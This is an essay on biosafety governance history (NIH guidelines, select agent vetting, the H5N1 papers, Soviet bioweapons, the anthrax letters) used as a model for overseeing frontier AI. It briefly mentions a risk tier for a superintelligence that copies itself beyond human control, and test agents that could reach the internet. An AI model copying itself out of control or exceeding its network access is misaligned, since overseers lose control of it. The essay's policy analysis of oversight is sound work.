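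NIH enforces the guidelines by threatening to withdraw money. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission. He lost some of his NIH grants and had to resign as head of his department.

No known epidemic has come from research under the guidelines. That is weak evidence that the guidelines work, because most of the experiments proved much safer than scientists had feared in 1974, and NIH relaxed the rules several times. The organisers of Asilomar also wanted to do the research themselves, and they kept biological weapons off the agenda.

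### Why companies fell outside the rules

NIH funds research and has no general power to regulate, so a company that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, started two months before the guidelines appeared. In 1977, members of Congress introduced bills to bring industry under the same rules. The bills failed after biologists lobbied against them and new experiments made the danger seem smaller. Many companies promised to comply voluntarily.

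Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. In 1977, after a panel of residents studied the question, the city made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone who did such research there, including companies. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city a few years later, so the rule evidently did not drive the industry away.

Federal policy still generally does not reach privately funded research unless it involves certain listed pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a broader policy that would cover natural germs as well as modified ones. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project, so a university with NIH grants could not avoid the rules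 by finding a private donor. Companies without NIH money would not be covered, and NIH asked the public how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

A rule of this kind would miss most of the important work in AI. It would bind university laboratories, which rarely train frontier models, but not the companies that do, because those companies get their money from investors and customers. The government could set safety conditions when it buys AI, but officials can also use a contract to weaken precautions, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. A law like the Cambridge ordinance would apply to companies whoever their customers were.

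### A biosafety committee for AI

Jordan, a scholar of public administration, wrote her paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. She wanted to go beyond general calls for review boards and work out what a board for AI research would look like. She took ideas from the boards that review research on people and animals, but considered biosafety committees the best model because they deal with the greatest scientific uncertainty.

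Jordan borrowed three features from the boards for human research: a short public statement of principles, a public register of projects, and a written promise by each institution to follow the rules. NIH has since proposed such a promise for biosafety. Under its draft, an institution would need NIH to approve its promise every four years instead of just registering its committee (NIH, 2026). Jordan also drew on animal research boards for the idea of "robot veterinarians", experts in AI with real power on the committee. She proposed that one member eventually speak for the AI systems.

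Her main borrowing from biosafety was a set of four risk groups. Higher groups need more review, as with germs.

| Risk group | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A game that adjusts to the player | Tell the local committee |
| 2 | Software that helps doctors diagnose but may erode their own skill | Local committee approves |
| 3 | An AI system to which people become emotionally attached | Local committee, with advice or review by a federal one |
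| 4 | A superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control | Local and federal committees |

The groups mainly concern what AI does to people's abilities and their sense of themselves. The definitions don't include hacking skill, so a committee would struggle to classify an agent that can break into hospital networks. Jordan would exempt the purchase of a commercial AI system to study its characteristics, which could let a researcher give a purchased model hacking tools without review. But her application form includes questions about network access and cybersecurity. If a committee had asked the evaluators those questions in July 2026, it might have noticed that their agents could reach the internet.

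The committee would have at least seven human members, only one of whom must come from outside. A biosafety committee has more outsiders, and in a company the other six members might be colleagues of the people whose project they judge. Jordan recognised that a federal committee would need authority from Congress. She also suggested studying whether IEEE or the International Organization for Standardization should set the standards for review or host an international committee, but did not recommend either.

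### Checking people and inspecting laboratories

The rules are stricter for several dozen of the most dangerous germs and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. They apply to companies as well as universities and government laboratories, and breaking them can be a crime. The health and agriculture departments run the scheme, called the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI, which is both a police force and a member of the American intelligence community, checks the people who want access to the germs and toxins.

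1. A registered laboratory identifies someone who has a legitimate need to handle a listed germ.
2. That person sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints, as the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) explains. An analyst searches criminal and other records for anything the law treats as disqualifying, such as a serious conviction or suspected involvement in terrorism.
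3. The FBI reports the result, and the health or agriculture department decides whether to allow access.

The two departments also inspect the laboratories. Their inspectors compare the germs in the freezers with the inventory, examine locks and air filters, and review staff training. They can suspend a laboratory that fails. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conducted 119, agriculture inspectors conducted 24, and the two conducted 53 together.

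In the same year, 8,902 people had active FBI assessments, and the programme denied access to 18. So few refusals may mean that people with disqualifying records do not apply, or that the criteria exclude few people who would be dangerous. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reviewed the FBI's part and found it effectively managed, with a clear standard for access. A clear standard is easier to apply fairly than an analyst's judgement of someone's character, but it misses more people who would be dangerous.

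AI oversight could divide the work in the same way. The FBI could check employees who are able to copy a frontier model, and would not need to understand how the model works. Engineers could inspect the networks on which the company tests the model, without needing access to criminal records. Deciding which models to cover would be harder, because an inspector can identify anthrax from a list but cannot tell what a model can do from its name.

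### The FBI and amateur biologists

The FBI's relations with people who practise biology outside institutions began badly. In 2004, Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had died in her sleep. The responders noticed laboratory equipment that he used in art about biotechnology, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria he had were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

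The FBI then tried a friendlier approach. From about 2009, its agents attended and helped sponsor iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living organisms. In 2012, it paid for amateur biologists from several countries to meet its agents in California. The best-known agent, Edward You, who had worked in biology, encouraged the amateurs to get to know their local FBI office and report anything suspicious.

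Many American participants welcomed the FBI's outreach, partly because an agent who knew them would be less likely to mistake their hobby for weapons work. Others, especially Europeans, disliked the idea of watching one another for the FBI and suspected that the agents had come to collect intelligence. There is no good public evidence that the outreach prevented an attack, though attempts are so rare that such evidence would be hard to find.

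An agency that hunts spies can therefore gain some trust from scientists if it sends people who understand the work and keep coming back. AI engineers would be harder to win over than hobbyists, because reporting a dangerous test may mean reporting their own employer.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams funded by NIH, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments might help both public health officials trying to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds and anyone trying to start a pandemic.

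The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel mostly of scientists, to review the two papers. In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, like the NSA when it reviewed cryptography papers in the 1980s. Flu researchers then agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

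The board reversed itself in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then, the revised papers had made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board had also heard more about the benefits for monitoring wild flu and received a classified briefing on the risk of misuse. Officials had failed to find a practical and lawful way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them.

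One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to get the result it wanted. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who opposes this kind of research and writes for a campaign group, makes a related complaint about NIH in *The Fauci factor*. He points out that NIH's leaders defended the experiments in the *Washington Post* in December 2011, before the papers appeared, and argues that this discouraged other virologists from speaking. NIH had paid for the research and also managed the board reviewing it, so the concern is reasonable even if the board's second decision was right.

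The board also reviewed the work too late. The viruses already existed, and Fouchier had described his work at a conference. The Dutch government made him obtain an export licence before he sent the final paper to an American journal, but nobody had required an equally public argument about the risks before he began. An AI review that starts 30 days before release is also too late, because the model has already been built.

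The current American review of AI models includes a way to share a dangerous product with selected partners first, which the board lacked. But the biologists at least knew what the board had recommended and could argue with its reasons.

### Risky research in 2026

The U.S. government revised its policy on dangerous pathogen research in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced all of these versions. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment when this could seriously harm society.

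Suppose a virologist wants to alter a flu virus to learn why it infects cows. She first states in writing whether the work might fall under the policy. If it might, a committee at her university assesses the risks and helps write a plan to keep the experiment within the rules. A new independent body then reviews both documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. If she breaks the rules, she or her university could lose federal research money for up to five years.

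The independent body must include experts in national security and law enforcement as well as biology and medicine. Intelligence agencies get "an opportunity to share information" but do not make the decision. The body must name its members and publish a yearly report. Executive Order 14409 reverses these roles for AI review, with the NSA's director deciding and civilian officials advising.

The pathogen policy also has problems. It bans an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but allows review of one with a "non-trivial likelihood" of it. Scientists may reasonably disagree about which description fits a given experiment. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

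The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the review body, and most of its passages gave them until mid-November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the body and the guidance were both in place. Any delay in setting up this oversight therefore holds up research, while AI releases can proceed even if the AI review starts late.

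According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new law, because the policy cannot ban privately funded work. A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board, but the bill also mainly covers federally funded research.

The policy also allows scientists to design dangerous organisms on a computer, with or without AI, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the organism in a federally funded laboratory. The White House science office will only monitor how AI and biology are developing together. Since the NSA's review covers only hacking, a model that was very good at designing viruses could fall outside both schemes.

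### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, a month after Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference. The convention banned biological weapons but, unlike the main treaty on nuclear weapons, provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

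The Soviet government had already started to expand its secret weapons programme. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used the new genetic methods to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence analysts suspected the truth but could not prove it from outside the country. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, came to find the Soviet explanation plausible. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could visit the city. His team mapped where the victims had been and showed that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

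The agencies were right about the accident but greatly underestimated the programme. They learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited four sites in 1991, their hosts hid equipment and gave evasive answers. President Yeltsin admitted the following year that the programme had existed.

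Scientists' own rules could not stop a programme that their government ran in secret, and the security services helped to hide it. The same could happen with a secret government AI project. A domestic overseer would need the right to enter government laboratories as well as private ones.

In July 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss cheating and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds.

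### The anthrax letters

Two months later, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, who was innocent and later received a $5.8 million settlement. It then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

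Part of the evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included several unusual variants, which investigators compared with more than 1,000 laboratory samples. The closest matches led to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that the match was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory before the letters were posted, but this evidence was never tested in court.

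If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the defence establishment, and the culprit had advised the investigators early on because he was an expert. The law at the time controlled transfers of dangerous germs between laboratories but required little vetting of the people who handled them. Congress created the present system of FBI checks the year after the attack. Those checks might not have stopped Ivins, who had no criminal record. A panel of psychiatrists later found that his medical history should have kept him away from anthrax, but the Army had not looked into it properly.

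A security agency that tests frontier models would face a similar danger from its own staff, and the NSA has already lost dangerous software. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England in 2017, used a hacking tool apparently stolen from the agency.

In biotechnology, however, military laboratories have to admit civilian inspectors. In July 2019, the CDC ordered Fort Detrick's biodefence laboratory to stop work on the most dangerous germs, partly because of problems decontaminating its waste water. The Army had to fix these problems before the work could fully resume. Executive Order 14409 gives no civilian agency a comparable power over the models the NSA holds.
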